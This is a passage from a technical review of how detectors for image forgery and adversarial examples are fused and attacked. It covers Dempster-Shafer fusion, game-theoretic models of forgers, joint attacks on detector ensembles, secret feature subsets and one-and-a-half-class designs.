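Fontani and colleagues tested the system on two sets of images. For the synthetic set, they automatically produced 4,800 forgeries by cutting a square from a picture and pasting it into the same place in a copy with a different compression history. They added 4,800 untouched images. For the realistic set, students made 70 forgeries with ordinary photo-editing software and supplied 70 originals.

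The trained combiner was a support vector machine (SVM) classifier, which received the five scores and the quality of the last compression. For the at-least-one rule, each tool was allowed a fifth of the permitted false alarms. A variant of that rule ignored combinations of detections that the compatibility rules exclude. The table shows the area under the detection curve up to a false-alarm rate of 30%, scaled so that a perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.15.

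| Method | Synthetic images | Realistic images |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster-Shafer fusion | 0.924 | 0.745 |
| Trained SVM | 0.921 | 0.631 |
| At-least-one rule | 0.882 | 0.536 |
| At-least-one rule with compatibility | 0.829 | 0.633 |
| Best single tool (ghost) | 0.779 | 0.559 |

The SVM did as well as Dempster-Shafer fusion on synthetic images but much worse on the students' forgeries, though the size of that gap is uncertain with only 140 images. On the same forgeries, the plain at-least-one rule did slightly worse than the ghost tool alone. Dempster-Shafer fusion beat every individual tool on this realistic set except at false-alarm rates below 2%, which are important when genuine files greatly outnumber fakes.

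Fontani and colleagues also removed one of the four types of splice from the SVM's training data, and its accuracy on that type dropped from 77.2% to 18.7%. An evasion attack is likely to have a similar effect on a trained combiner, because it suppresses some traces and leaves others, producing combinations of scores that were absent from the combiner's training data. The Dempster-Shafer system avoids this problem because it needs examples for only one tool at a time. It was also fairly insensitive to errors in the reliability values. When the researchers added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.15 to these values, the area under the curve varied with a standard deviation of only 0.02.

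None of these tests included an attacker. Fontani and colleagues nevertheless expected fusion to make counter-forensics harder, since hiding one trace may create others that different tools can detect. Cozzolino (2013) assumes that a forger who understands any one technique can eventually trick it, and concludes that analysts need several different tools.

### Looking for the traces of hiding

Fontani, Bonchi and colleagues (2014) tested this expectation in *Countering anti-forensics by means of data fusion*. They added tools that look for the side effects of counter-forensic methods, so that a forger who evades one tool may set off another. This complicates the relations between traces, because when hiding succeeds, the JPEG tools should find nothing while the new tools find signs of hiding. A simple average would treat this disagreement as mixed evidence, but a compatibility table can list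 it as one of the patterns that a forgery produces.

For example, suppose a forger has hidden the double compression, and the JPEG tool assigns 0.7 to "absent" and 0.3 to "don't know". On its own, this result points to a genuine image. A second tool, which looks for signs of hiding, assigns 0.6 to "present", 0.1 to "absent" and 0.3 to "don't know". Combining the two gives a belief of 0.6 that there is at least one suspicious trace and 0.07 that there are none.

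The test was again splicing detection in JPEG images, with a forger who used two counter-forensic methods. According to the abstract, which gives no detection rates, fusion "strongly limits" the effectiveness of these methods. The result shows that the side effects of ready-made hiding tools can expose a forger. But because the forger used existing methods and did not optimise the changes against the fused system, it is still unclear what an adaptive attacker could do, for instance with a joint attack like the one researchers tried on three combined detectors in 2017.

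Barni and colleagues raise this objection to detectors of counter-forensic traces in general, because an analyst who relies on one assumes that the attacker will keep attacking the old system. The criticism carries some weight because Mauro Barni worked on both the 2013 framework and the 2014 study.

### A game between forger and analyst

Game theory can remove that assumption by letting both sides adapt. Stamm (2012), in *Digital Multimedia Forensics and Anti-Forensics*, applied it to deleting frames from a video. Video compression arranges frames in groups, storing some frames whole and predicting most others from their neighbours. For the predicted frames, it keeps only the estimated motion and the prediction error. Deleting frames and recompressing the video shifts the group boundaries, so some frames are now predicted from a frame that used to belong to another group. Their prediction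 error jumps, and if all groups have the same length, the jumps recur at regular intervals.

Stamm's detectors used these jumps to detect at least 85% of edited videos, with a false alarm rate below 5%, in tests based on 36 short standard clips. He then found a way to hide the jumps by raising the prediction error of the frames between them. This requires storing poor estimates of the motion, which leaves another trace. A second detector estimates the true motion from the decoded video and compares it with the stored values.

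The forger can apply the hiding method at any strength k from 0 to 1. As k increases, the method leaves less evidence of the deletion but more evidence of itself. The analyst uses the at-least-one rule and divides a limited total false alarm rate between the two detectors. A larger share makes one detector more sensitive and the other less so. The analyst wants to maximise the probability that at least one detector catches the forgery. The forger wants to minimise that probability and any visible damage, though in this case the hiding method adds no distortion to the picture.

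A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. The table uses invented detection rates to show how one arises when the total false-alarm rate is held at 5%.

| Analyst's false-alarm allowance | No hiding | Half strength | Full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the deletion detector | 90% | 50% | 5% |
| Split between the two | 80% | 60% | 70% |
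| All to the hiding detector | 5% | 45% | 80% |

If the analyst gives the whole allowance to one detector, the forger can cut detection to 5%. If the analyst splits it, the forger's best response is half-strength hiding, which is still detected 60% of the time. The analyst can't do better than the split against half-strength hiding, so these two strategies form the equilibrium. The 60% is a fairer measure of the fused system than the 90% and 80% that the detectors reach against a forger who chooses badly.

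In Stamm's version, the analyst moves first and the forger responds. Stamm searched for the equilibrium numerically because the detection rates have no known formula. Repeating the search with different false-alarm limits gives a curve of the detection rates the analyst can expect when both sides choose well.

Stamm also proposed a stricter measure of a hiding method's success. Some forgeries escape detection without any hiding, so he counted only those the detector would otherwise have caught. A related measure, susceptibility, compares the fall in the detection rate with the largest possible fall, which would leave the detector guessing at random.

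The equilibrium holds only for the moves the game allows. Stamm's forger can vary the strength of one known method but can't invent another, such as an attack computed against both detectors at once. The game therefore only partly corrects the assumption that the forger is passive.

### One attack after another

Even without a joint attack, a forger can target known detectors in turn. Boato, De Natale and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial mimicry attacks against image splicing forensics*, did this to two later splicing detectors that map suspect areas of an image. Noiseprint relies on noise residuals, while EXIF-SC judges whether patches came from photographs with the same camera metadata. The attacker knew each detector's feature extractor but not its later steps. The table shows each detector's AUROC for separating forged from untouched pixels on DSO-1, a standard image set.

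| Detectors attacked | Noiseprint | EXIF-SC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Noiseprint only | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| EXIF-SC only | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Noiseprint, then EXIF-SC | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| EXIF-SC, then Noiseprint | 0.52 | 0.69 |

An attack on one detector did little harm to the other, which supports combining different features. Attacking both in turn weakened both, although the attack on EXIF-SC partly undid an earlier one on Noiseprint. Boato and colleagues did not fuse the two detectors, but their attacks were also designed to make an authentic area of the picture look forged. After the attacks in either order, both detectors picked out this decoy with an AUROC of at least 0.92. Under Dempster's rule, such agreement would strengthen the false belief that the decoy was forged.

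## One attack against three combined detectors, 2017

When Boato and colleagues attacked two splicing detectors in turn, the second attack could partly undo the first. A joint attack avoids this by searching for one change that fools all the detectors at once. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) used joint attacks to test whether several weak defences combine into a strong one. They believed theirs was the first systematic study of the question.

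The detectors protect an object classifier, which sorts pictures into classes such as cats and trucks, against pictures altered to make it pick a wrong class. They don't look for forgeries. An attack succeeds only if the classifier picks a wrong class and no detector flags the picture.

Other researchers had designed the three detectors separately, and each uses a different representation of the picture. The detector by Gong et al. is a neural network trained to separate ordinary pictures from altered ones using the raw image. The one by Metzen et al. is trained for the same task on the values in the classifier's inner convolutional layers. The one by Feinman et al. estimates how typical the values in the classifier's final hidden layer are of the predicted class. He et al. combined the three detectors with the at-least-one rule.

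### From three detectors to one function

Let $D_j(x)$ be the score of detector j, positive if it flags the picture x and negative if it doesn't. The at-least-one rule then amounts to taking the maximum:

$$D(x) = \max_j D_j(x)$$

D(x) is above zero exactly when at least one detector flags the picture, so an attacker who pushes this one number below zero has fooled all three. The attacker must also fool the classifier, which gives each of its N classes a score $F(x)_i$ and picks the highest. He and colleagues therefore left these scores as they are and added an extra class for "altered" pictures, with the score

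$$A(x) = \bigl(1 + D(x)\bigr)\,\max_{k} F(x)_k.$$

Suppose the highest class score is 5 and the detectors give −2, −0.5 and 0.4. The maximum is 0.4, so the extra class gets (1 + 0.4) × 5 = 7 and wins, and the system flags the picture. If the attacker lowers the third score to −0.1, the extra class gets only 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and the picture passes. The whole system now has the form of an ordinary classifier, so a standard attack can search for the smallest change that makes it choose a wrong class other than "altered".

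This construction comes from Carlini and Wagner's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), which used it against single detectors. They found that the attack's success depends heavily on the choice of function. A detector that adds randomness to the network still caught 60% of the altered pictures from their first attack, but a better-chosen function raised the attack's success rate to 98%.

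He and colleagues tested the three detectors on CIFAR-10, using the correctly classified pictures from a random sample of 100. Without detectors, the average L2 change needed to fool the classifier was 0.11, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. With all three detectors in place, it was 0.18, which is about 60% larger but still invisible. If the change were spread evenly over a picture's 3,072 colour values, each would shift by about 0.5 without detectors and 0.8 with them, on a scale of 0 to 255.

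By the geometric argument, the increase should have been larger if the detectors were independent. The attacker has to meet four conditions, one for the classifier and one for each detector, so the required change would have doubled if the margins were equal and the gradients were at right angles. Much of the increase also probably came from one detector. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the detectors one at a time on CIFAR-10, the Gong detector raised the required change by less than 5%, and the Metzen detector raised it by 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227. Their classifier had a different baseline, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the full combination required a change only about a fifth larger than the Metzen detector alone did.

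These detectors performed poorly even against attackers who ignored them. Carlini and Wagner found that, under a strong attack of this kind, the Gong detector caught 70% of altered pictures with a false-alarm rate of 40%, and the Metzen detector caught 81% with a rate of 28%. The experiment therefore shows that combining weak detectors does not necessarily produce a strong one, but it does not show what happens when the individual detectors are good.

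### Attacks on one detector at a time

He and colleagues also computed changes against each detector separately and checked how often these fooled the other two.

| Attack computed against | Fooled Gong detector | Fooled Metzen detector | Fooled Feinman detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong (raw image) | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen (inner layers) | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman (final hidden layer) | 21% | 18% | 100% |

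They concluded that the combination adds little because attacks transfer between detectors. But the 96% and 92% in the last column probably reflect a detector that hardly works on these pictures. Carlini and Wagner found that Feinman's method scored the altered picture as more natural than the original in 80% of cases on CIFAR-10, so an attacker can fool it with almost no effort.

This also explains the low figures in the bottom row. If the Feinman detector barely constrains the attacker, changes computed against it are close to an ordinary attack on the classifier, which is not designed to evade the other two detectors. So 21% and 18% are roughly the rates at which an ordinary attack evades the Gong and Metzen detectors, respectively. Targeting the Gong detector raised the rate for the Metzen detector from 18% to 43%, and targeting the Metzen detector raised the rate for the Gong detector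 from 21% to 51%. Evading one therefore helps evade the other, perhaps because both learned the same task.

Even so, the at-least-one rule would have caught at least 57% of the attacks aimed only at the Gong detector and 49% of those aimed only at the Metzen detector. Tests using only these attacks would have made the combination look useful, but the joint attack removed that advantage with a small extra change to the picture.

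### Two ensembles designed as a unit

He and colleagues also attacked two defences whose parts were meant to complement each other. In *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017), the system runs the classifier on the original picture and on simplified copies, and flags the picture if the predictions differ too much. One copy has fewer colour levels, which erases small changes to many pixels. The other is smoothed, which erases large changes to a few pixels. The joint attack succeeded on every picture, with these average L2 changes:

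| Defence | MNIST (handwritten digits) | CIFAR-10 (photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Smoothing | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Fewer colour levels | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Both combined | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On CIFAR-10, fooling both parts apparently took a smaller change than fooling one. But a picture that fools the combination must normally fool each part as well, so the smallest change that fools one part should be no larger than the smallest that fools both. The search against colour reduction alone probably missed the smallest change, because this step blocks the gradient and He and colleagues had to rely on repeated random starts. They describe the change of 4.76 on MNIST as very small, but Carlini and Wagner reported that people begin to notice changes to these digits at about 3.8.

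Xu and colleagues replied with a much stricter threshold for flagging digits. The same attack then succeeded on 68% of them, but on only 1% when no pixel could change by more than 0.3 of the full range. They applied that limit by trimming the changes in finished attacks, and an attacker who searched within the limit from the start would probably do better. When they randomly varied the cut-off between black and white, the success rate without the pixel limit fell from 68% to 17%, but an attack prepared for three different cut-offs raised it to 46.5%. Designers' own tests deserve some caution, because Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks.

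The other defence, by Abbasi and Gagné, combines one classifier for all ten digits with twenty specialists that each cover only some of them. To make the defence fully confident in a wrong digit, an attacker must fool the general classifier and the ten specialists that cover that digit. If these classifiers had equal margins and gradients at right angles, this would take 3.3 times the change needed to fool one. The attack by He and colleagues succeeded on every picture with 1.8 times the change needed for one classifier. Gagné later wrote, in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (Philippon and Gagné, 2023), that most ensemble defences remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

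### What carries over to media forensics

The maximum-score function works for detectors in any feature domain, as long as the attacker can compute or approximate how each score changes with the pixels. Joint attacks have improved since 2017. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) reports attacks on four published detectors, each attacked together with the classifier it guards. One of the four used features from steganalysis, as many forensic tools do. In every case the classifier's accuracy fell to 0% and the detector did worse than random guessing.

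The small size of the pictures probably didn't make the attack easier. A full-size photograph gives an attacker far more values to adjust, and Carlini and Wagner cite earlier work showing that classifiers of larger photographs are even easier to attack. But changes that average less than one brightness level are easily lost. Saving the picture in an ordinary file rounds every value to a whole level, and a social media platform may then compress it again.

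The attacker's white-box access matters more. He and colleagues gave the attacker the classifier, all three detectors and their parameters. A platform could keep these secret, but secrecy may not help much if the attacker knows the design and can train a copy. Carlini and Wagner trained a copy of the Metzen detector on MNIST, and changes computed against the copy fooled the original 84% of the time, or 98% with 28% more distortion. He and colleagues did not run this test on the three combined detectors.

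The attacker's task also differs from a forger's. An attacker on an object classifier starts with a genuine picture that the detectors accept, so the only traces to detect are those the attack leaves. A forger doesn't have to fool an object classifier, but starts with a fake that already carries traces in several domains and has to remove or mask them all. Neither task is obviously harder, so the increase from 0.11 to 0.18 can't be used to estimate how much harder fusion makes a forger's task.

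Finally, two of the three detectors took their input from the classifier under attack. A change that moves a picture into another class also changes the values in the classifier's hidden layers, so the classifier's output and the inputs to these detectors were connected. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* similarly reports that a standard attack fooled every classifier in an ensemble because they shared one architecture. Forensic detectors based on compression histories, noise residuals and CLIP features have less in common.

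### Shared layers and separate inputs

Debicha, Bauwens and colleagues (2022), in *TAD*, directly compared the two arrangements in intrusion detection systems, which classify computer network traffic as harmless or malicious. They added detectors for traffic that an attacker had altered to look harmless. In the serial design, three detectors started as copies of the first layer, the first two layers and the first three layers of a single neural network, so all received the same input. In the parallel design, they divided the traffic's features into groups and gave each group its own neural network and detector.

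The table shows average scores over several pairings of training and test attacks. Half of the samples were altered, so a detector that flags nothing scores 50%.

| Design and dataset | Best single detector | Majority vote | Dempster-Shafer fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial, NSL-KDD | 70.0% | 69.9% | 70.7% |
| Serial, CIC-IDS2017 | 76.3% | 76.7% | 78.3% |
| Parallel, NSL-KDD | 73.7% | 65.1% | 81.9% |
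| Parallel, CIC-IDS2017 | 87.0% | 80.1% | 88.7% |

Fusion added little in the serial design. The three detectors had similar scores, so Debicha and colleagues inferred that the detectors gave the same answer on most samples and made the same mistakes, though they didn't measure this agreement directly. In the parallel design, the detectors differed widely because many attacks altered only some of the features. Dempster-Shafer fusion gained eight percentage points on one dataset and less than two on the other. Majority voting did worse than the best single detector because the detectors that received no altered features often outvoted the few that did.

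This supports giving detectors separate inputs, but only against an attacker who doesn't know about them, because the attacks targeted the intrusion detection system alone. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) has the same gap. It proposes the at-least-one rule for malware detectors hardened against different kinds of change, but leaves the test against a joint attack to future work.

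### More scores from one network

Researchers still combine several measurements of a single network, and joint attacks still defeat most of the benefit. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) combined a score for inconsistencies between a classifier's layers with a score for unstable predictions. Against a standard set of attacks that ignored the detector, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.9999 on CIFAR-10. Under a joint attack with a budget of 8/255, the system correctly classified or flagged only 21% to 23% of the pictures at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The gradients of the two scores were nearly at right angles on a typical picture (the median correlation was −0.05), so diverse gradients alone were not enough to resist the attack here either.

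With a classifier trained to resist attacks, the figure rose to 93%. Two rival detectors also improved greatly with the same kind of classifier, which suggests that most of the gain came from hardening the classifier and not from fusion. Adding a third score doesn't seem to stop an attacker who knows the detector. *TriScore* (2026) reports that such an attacker got 86% to 99% of inputs, depending on the network, both misclassified and past its three-score detector.

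*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) combines predictions from different layers of one network. It rescales them and takes the third-highest score for each class, so that one or two misled layers can't decide the result. Zhang and colleagues re-evaluated this defence in 2024 and measured how much each step of their attack contributed. A longer standard search lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 54%, and replacing the fusion rule with a plain average when computing the changes to the images lowered it to 33%. Averaging over the random noise lowered it to 28%, and further refinements to 11%.

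In the first version of this re-evaluation, Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr reported near-zero accuracy. Fort (2025) showed in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* why this was too low. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured its budget of 8/255 from the previous round's output instead of the original picture, so the total change could reach 160/255. For the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues saved the altered pictures and checked them with a separate program. In Fort's preliminary test, a larger version of the defence kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under attack, compared with 14% for the version that Zhang and colleagues attacked.

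## Secret feature subsets and one-and-a-half-class detectors, 2018–2019

The attacker in the 2017 experiments had full access to every detector. An analyst can respond by keeping part of the detector secret or by reshaping the region that the detector accepts as genuine. In 2018 and 2019, research teams that included Mauro Barni and Benedetta Tondi of the University of Siena tried both. Each design uses only one feature domain, so any protection it gives must come from secrecy or from the shape of the region.

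Both designs were first tested on SPAM (subtractive pixel adjacency matrix) features, the simplest of the feature sets built on noise residuals. Nowroozi (2020) describes how to compute them in *Machine Learning Techniques for Image Forensics in Adversarial Setting*. The program takes the difference between each pixel and its neighbour in eight directions and cuts the differences off at −3 and 3, which leaves seven possible values. It then records how often each combination of three successive differences occurs. The 343 combinations are recorded separately for the diagonals and for the horizontal and vertical directions, which gives 686 features.

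### A secret key that picks the features

In *Secure Detection of Image Manipulation by means of Random Feature Selection* (2018), Chen, Tondi and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the type of classifier, the training data and all 686 features. The analyst uses a secret key to pick k features at random and trains the detector on those alone. Without the key, the attacker can't compute this detector's gradient. The obvious alternative is to attack a detector that uses all the features and hope the attack also fools the hidden one.

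There are about 10^38 ways to pick 20 features out of 686, but an attacker can succeed without guessing the right subset, because a single change that misleads the detectors for most subsets is enough. The size of the key is therefore a poor measure of security, which depends on how an attack on the full feature set affects a typical subset.

Chen and colleagues worked this out for a simple model in which the features follow bell curves, with average values u for manipulated images and −u for genuine ones. Let z be the distance between the full detector's average score for manipulated images and its threshold, in standard deviations. A subset of the features reduces this distance to $\sqrt{\eta}\,z$, where η lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the analyst keeps fewer features. The attacker takes the shortest route to the full detector's threshold and multiplies the step by α, so α = 1 just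 reaches the threshold and α = 2 goes equally far beyond it. If the features are independent and vary equally, the distance for the hidden detector becomes

$$z_{att} = \frac{-(\alpha-1)\,z}{\sqrt{1/\eta+\alpha^2-2\alpha}},$$

where a negative value means that the detector misses most manipulated images.

With z = 4 and a subset with η = 0.1, such as 30 out of 300 equally informative features, the hidden detector misses 10% of manipulated images when there is no attack. At α = 1.2 it misses 60%, while the full detector misses practically all of them. At α = 2 the hidden detector misses 90%, because the attack has exactly reversed its average score. So if the features are independent, an attacker can cancel most of the benefit of secrecy by doubling the change.

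Keeping the feature subset secret protects the detector better when the features are correlated. Suppose an edit raises two features with a correlation of 0.8, and raises the first twice as much as the second. The best detector using both features doubles the first and subtracts the second, since the subtraction cancels much of the random variation they share. To evade it, the attacker lowers the first feature and raises the second. But if the hidden detector uses only the second feature, raising that feature makes the image look more manipulated.

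With many correlated features, the attack can end up almost at right angles to the direction that would fool the hidden detector, so strengthening the attack in the same direction achieves little. Chen and colleagues saw this in simulations with 300 features, especially when the features had similar variances. But when the analyst kept very few features, the detector could no longer recognise manipulated images even without an attack.

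### Tests on contrast enhancement and median filtering

For real images, Chen and colleagues trained SVM detectors to recognise adaptive histogram equalisation, which raises the contrast of each part of a picture separately, and median filtering, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours. They used 1,400 photographs for training and 600 for testing, and repeated each test with 100 random feature subsets.

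With all 686 features, the detectors made no mistakes on unattacked images, and white-box attacks fooled them every time. The root-mean-square change to the pixels was only 0.5 brightness levels, on a scale of 0 to 255, for histogram equalisation and 0.4 for median filtering with a 3 by 3 window. Attacks that went further past the threshold needed 0.6 and 0.5 respectively.

The same altered images were much less successful against detectors that used 20 secret features:

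| Manipulation | Missed without attack | Missed under pixel attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive histogram equalisation | 1.3% | 36% to 55% |
| Median filtering (3 by 3) | 0% | 29% to 59% |

The ranges cover attacks of different strengths. The strongest changed the pixels only about a third more than the weakest, so a forger can succeed much more often by adding a little distortion. Chen and colleagues conclude that secrecy cuts the success rate from nearly 100% to less than 40%, but this holds only for the weaker attacks. They suggest that such odds may deter a forger who must be certain of success, but someone who posts many fakes and needs only a few to pass would probably accept those odds.

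Chen and colleagues also let the attacker change the 686 feature values directly. This favours the attacker, since there may be no real image with the resulting values. The full detector for histogram equalisation then failed after a change of about 5% in the length of the feature vector, and the one for median filtering after about 12%. Secret subsets still helped, particularly when the analyst first scaled all features to the same variance. With scaled features, the share of missed histogram-equalised images began to fall once the detector used fewer than about 600 features under the weakest attack, or 400 under the strongest. Without an attack, accuracy fell little until the detector used very few features. Even with a single unscaled feature, it identified about 80% of histogram-equalised images and 70% of median-filtered ones.

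An adaptive attacker would know that the analyst uses a secret subset of features. To imitate such an attacker, Chen and colleagues trained 50 or 100 detectors on random subsets of the same size as the analyst's and attacked their average output. This worked about as well as attacking the full detector for histogram equalisation, and less well for median filtering. The result is encouraging for the analyst, but the attack worked better with 100 detectors than with 50, and the researchers tried it only on unscaled feature values, not on pixels.

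### Secret subsets of neural-network features

In *Effectiveness of random deep feature selection for securing image manipulation detectors*, Barni, Nowroozi and colleagues (2019) extended the method to features that a neural network learns. They kept the network's early layers, picked some of those layers' outputs at random and trained a new classifier on them. The attacker had full access to the original network but didn't know about the new classifier.

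The table gives results for one of their two networks, with its final layers retrained. The rows without an attack show overall accuracy, and the others show the share of attacked images that the detector still detected. FGSM and PGD are standard gradient attacks, and both fooled the original network at least 98% of the time.

| Manipulation and attack | All 1,728 features | 30 features | 10 features |
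|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing, no attack | 98.0% | 97.0% | 95.0% |
| Resizing, FGSM | 0.6% | 43.4% | 55.7% |
| Median filtering, no attack | 99.0% | 96.8% | 93.2% |
| Median filtering, FGSM | 4.3% | 30.8% | 44.5% |
| Median filtering, PGD | 81.9% | 79.7% | 80.6% |

Random selection helped a lot against FGSM. But in the last row, retraining the final layers on part of the original data was enough to stop most attacks, and random selection gave no further protection. With the other network, randomly selecting 10 of the 3,200 features lowered the detection of resized images under FGSM from 75.2% to 59.9%, and accuracy without an attack from 100% to 78.6%.

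An attack that barely crosses one detector's threshold can fail when the threshold moves slightly, so this protection may partly reflect weak attacks. Li, Tondi and colleagues (2020) pushed attacks further past the threshold in *Increased-confidence Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Counter-Forensics*. This raised the success rate of transfer attacks between median-filtering detectors from 0–27% to 84–97%, with changes that remained small. Those detectors used different network designs, not secret subsets, but the result shows that failed transfer in a forensic test is weak evidence of security.

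### A closed region for genuine images

A conventional detector learns from two classes of examples, genuine and manipulated, and divides the whole feature space between them, including regions where it has seen no examples. An attacker can therefore move a manipulated image into an empty region on the genuine side without making it resemble a real photograph.

For example, suppose a detector uses two features, and all genuine images lie within 1 unit of (0, 0). Manipulated images are scattered around (4, 0), and the detector draws a straight border halfway between the two centres. A manipulated image at (4, 3) needs to move only 2 units to reach the border at (2, 3), where there are no genuine images. If the detector instead accepts only images within 1 unit of (0, 0), the manipulated image has to move 4 units.

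Some recent detectors of AI-generated images also leave the region they classify as genuine unbounded. The reconstruction-based detectors that Demchenko and colleagues tested treat a large difference between an image and its reconstruction as a sign that the image is real, so the attack increases that difference. Since no difference is too large to count as real, the attacker doesn't have to match the values of real photographs. The altered images also fooled other detectors that rely on the same principle.

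A one-class classifier learns a closed region from examples of one class and rejects everything outside it, ignoring what the analyst knows about the other class. If it learns only from genuine photographs, it has no information about the traces of median filtering, so it makes more mistakes than a two-class classifier when there is no attack. To get the advantages of both types, Biggio and Corona combined one-class and two-class classifiers for spam and malware detection in *One-and-a-half-class multiple classifier systems for secure learning against evasion attacks*.

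*Improving the Security of Image Manipulation Detection* (Barni, Nowroozi and Tondi, 2019) adapted this design to image forensics. Three SVMs receive the same 686 SPAM features. One is an ordinary two-class classifier, another learns only from genuine images, and the third learns only from manipulated images. Their scores go to a fourth SVM, a one-class classifier that learns which combinations of scores are typical of genuine images. When tuning the one-class classifiers, Barni and colleagues gave missed manipulations four to nine times as much weight as false alarms, which favours small acceptance regions for genuine images.

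### The cost of a white-box attack

Barni and colleagues tested the design on detecting resizing, median filtering and contrast enhancement by adaptive histogram equalisation. Without an attack, the combined detector performed almost as well as the two-class classifier, with an AUROC of 0.99 on each task compared with 1. The one-class classifiers scored between 0.95 and 0.99.

They then attacked 100 images per task with full access to the detector. Attacks on the two-class classifier always fooled it but never fooled the combined detector. Attacks on the combined detector also succeeded every time, but they required larger changes:

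| Manipulation | Mean squared change, two-class | Mean squared change, combined | Approximate increase in L2 size | Share of pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing | 0.10 | 0.17 | 1.30 times | from 9.5% to 13.4% |
| Median filtering | 0.22 | 0.60 | 1.65 times | from 15.1% to 25.1% |
| Contrast enhancement | 0.27 | 0.43 | 1.26 times | from 12.3% to 15.1% |

The changes remained very faint, with a root-mean-square size below 0.8 brightness levels in every case. Their relative increases, though, were similar to the factor of 1.41 expected from the geometric argument for adding a second detector with a gradient perpendicular to the first's. Because all the classifiers here used the same features, an increase of this size in a system that fuses several domains doesn't prove that the variety of domains caused it. Testing that would require a comparison with an equally elaborate system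 that uses a single domain.

Unexpectedly, the attack on the combined detector rarely moved images into the closed region of the classifier trained on genuine images. Only 1% of the altered images entered it for resizing, 20% for median filtering and 23% for contrast enhancement. Barni and colleagues found that the attack succeeded mainly by pushing the two-class score far to the genuine side. The final classifier apparently labelled images with such extreme scores genuine even when the one-class classifiers gave conflicting results, much as one detector's extreme error can dominate an average.

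Under the at-least-one rule, the two one-class classifiers would have caught at least 99% of these altered images for resizing, 80% for median filtering and 86% for contrast enhancement. But the attacker had no reason to fool them separately, so these figures don't show how well the rule would resist an attack designed for it. Barni and colleagues also didn't attack the one-class classifiers on their own, so the experiment doesn't directly measure how much protection a closed region gives.

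They also attacked a conventional neural-network detector for comparison. Fooling it took a mean squared change of 0.055 for resizing, 0.094 for median filtering and 0.347 for contrast enhancement, less than for the combined detector on every task. The comparison is rough because they used a different attack on the network and had to fool it on only half of an image's patches.

*Employing Deep Ensemble Learning for Improving the Security of Computer Networks* (2022) uses a neural-network version of the design to classify network traffic. In one of its tests, an attack on the two-class part never fooled the combined classifier. This matches the 2019 result for an attacker who targets only one part, but it does not show how hard it would be to attack the whole classifier.

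### What each design needs

Random feature selection works only while the key stays secret. Chen and colleagues assumed that an attacker cannot submit images and see the verdicts, but a public checking service lets users do this. Nowroozi lists as an open question how much such queries would reveal about the key. If the key leaks, the attacker is back in the white-box setting until the analyst picks new features and retrains, which takes fairly little computation for an SVM. Some recent two-stream detectors instead use fresh randomness each time they run. *Attack-Aware Deepfake Detection under Counter-Forensic Manipulations* (2025) finds this type of defence missing from earlier work.

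Secrecy can give much stronger protection when the key changes the detector's task and not just its inputs. *SPRINT* (Yao and Juarez, 2025) does this for a related problem, identifying which generator made an image. For each generator, it secretly chooses a set of pixel positions and trains a network to predict the values there. It then attributes an image to the generator whose network has the lowest prediction error. An attacker who trains a substitute with the wrong key gets a network that predicts different pixels and so approximates the real one poorly.

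With 12 generators, the method was 99.17% accurate. Attackers who knew everything except the key, and couldn't query the detector, succeeded in at most about 1% of cases. The protection fell sharply when a substantial part of the secret leaked.

The one-and-a-half-class design does not depend on a secret, but it needs one-class classifiers that fit genuine images closely, which are hard to train. In the resizing test, JPEG compression at quality 85 reduced the accuracy of the classifier trained on genuine images to 71%. The two-class classifier still reached 90% and the combined detector 88%, so the two-class part made up for most of this weakness. A small region for genuine images may also make it easier for an attacker to discredit a real photograph, because a smaller change may be enough to push it outside the region.

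The survey *Fully AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) describes detectors that use models trained only on real pictures, for example by checking how well such a model can restore a shrunken image. These models can be difficult to find because, as the survey warns, the training data for large general-purpose vision models may already include AI-generated images.

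## Attacks that work on pixels and frequencies together, from 2022

The defences of 2018 and 2019 each used only one feature domain. Fusing a pixel detector with a frequency detector helps only if a change that fools one usually fails against the other. In *Exploring Frequency Adversarial Attacks for Face Forgery Detection*, Jia, Ma and colleagues (2022) tried to find single changes that fool detectors in both domains. Their attack alters a fake face in small steps, one computed on the pixels and the next on the DCT coefficients, and swaps the order of the two after each round.

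### One picture, two descriptions

The attacker doesn't need a separate change for each domain, because pixels and DCT coefficients describe the same picture and the chain rule converts gradients between them. In fact, with the usual scaling, a plain gradient step in DCT space is the same as one in pixel space. The two differ only because attacks of this kind use the sign of the gradient and ignore its size, so they move every value up or down by the same amount. If g is the pixel gradient and T the DCT matrix, the two steps are

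$$\text{pixel step} = \operatorname{sign}(g), \qquad \text{DCT step} = T^{\top}\operatorname{sign}(Tg).$$

In a two-pixel image where the gradient is (3, 1), raising the first pixel helps the attacker three times as much as raising the second. The pixel step raises both by 1. The DCT of two pixels is their sum and their difference, each divided by √2, so the gradient becomes (2.83, 1.41). Raising both coefficients by 1 and converting back to pixels gives (1.41, 0), so only the first pixel changes. Both steps have the same L2 size and help the attacker, but they produce different images. Alternating between them gives the attacker another way to evade the detector, and the resulting image may be better or worse at fooling other detectors.

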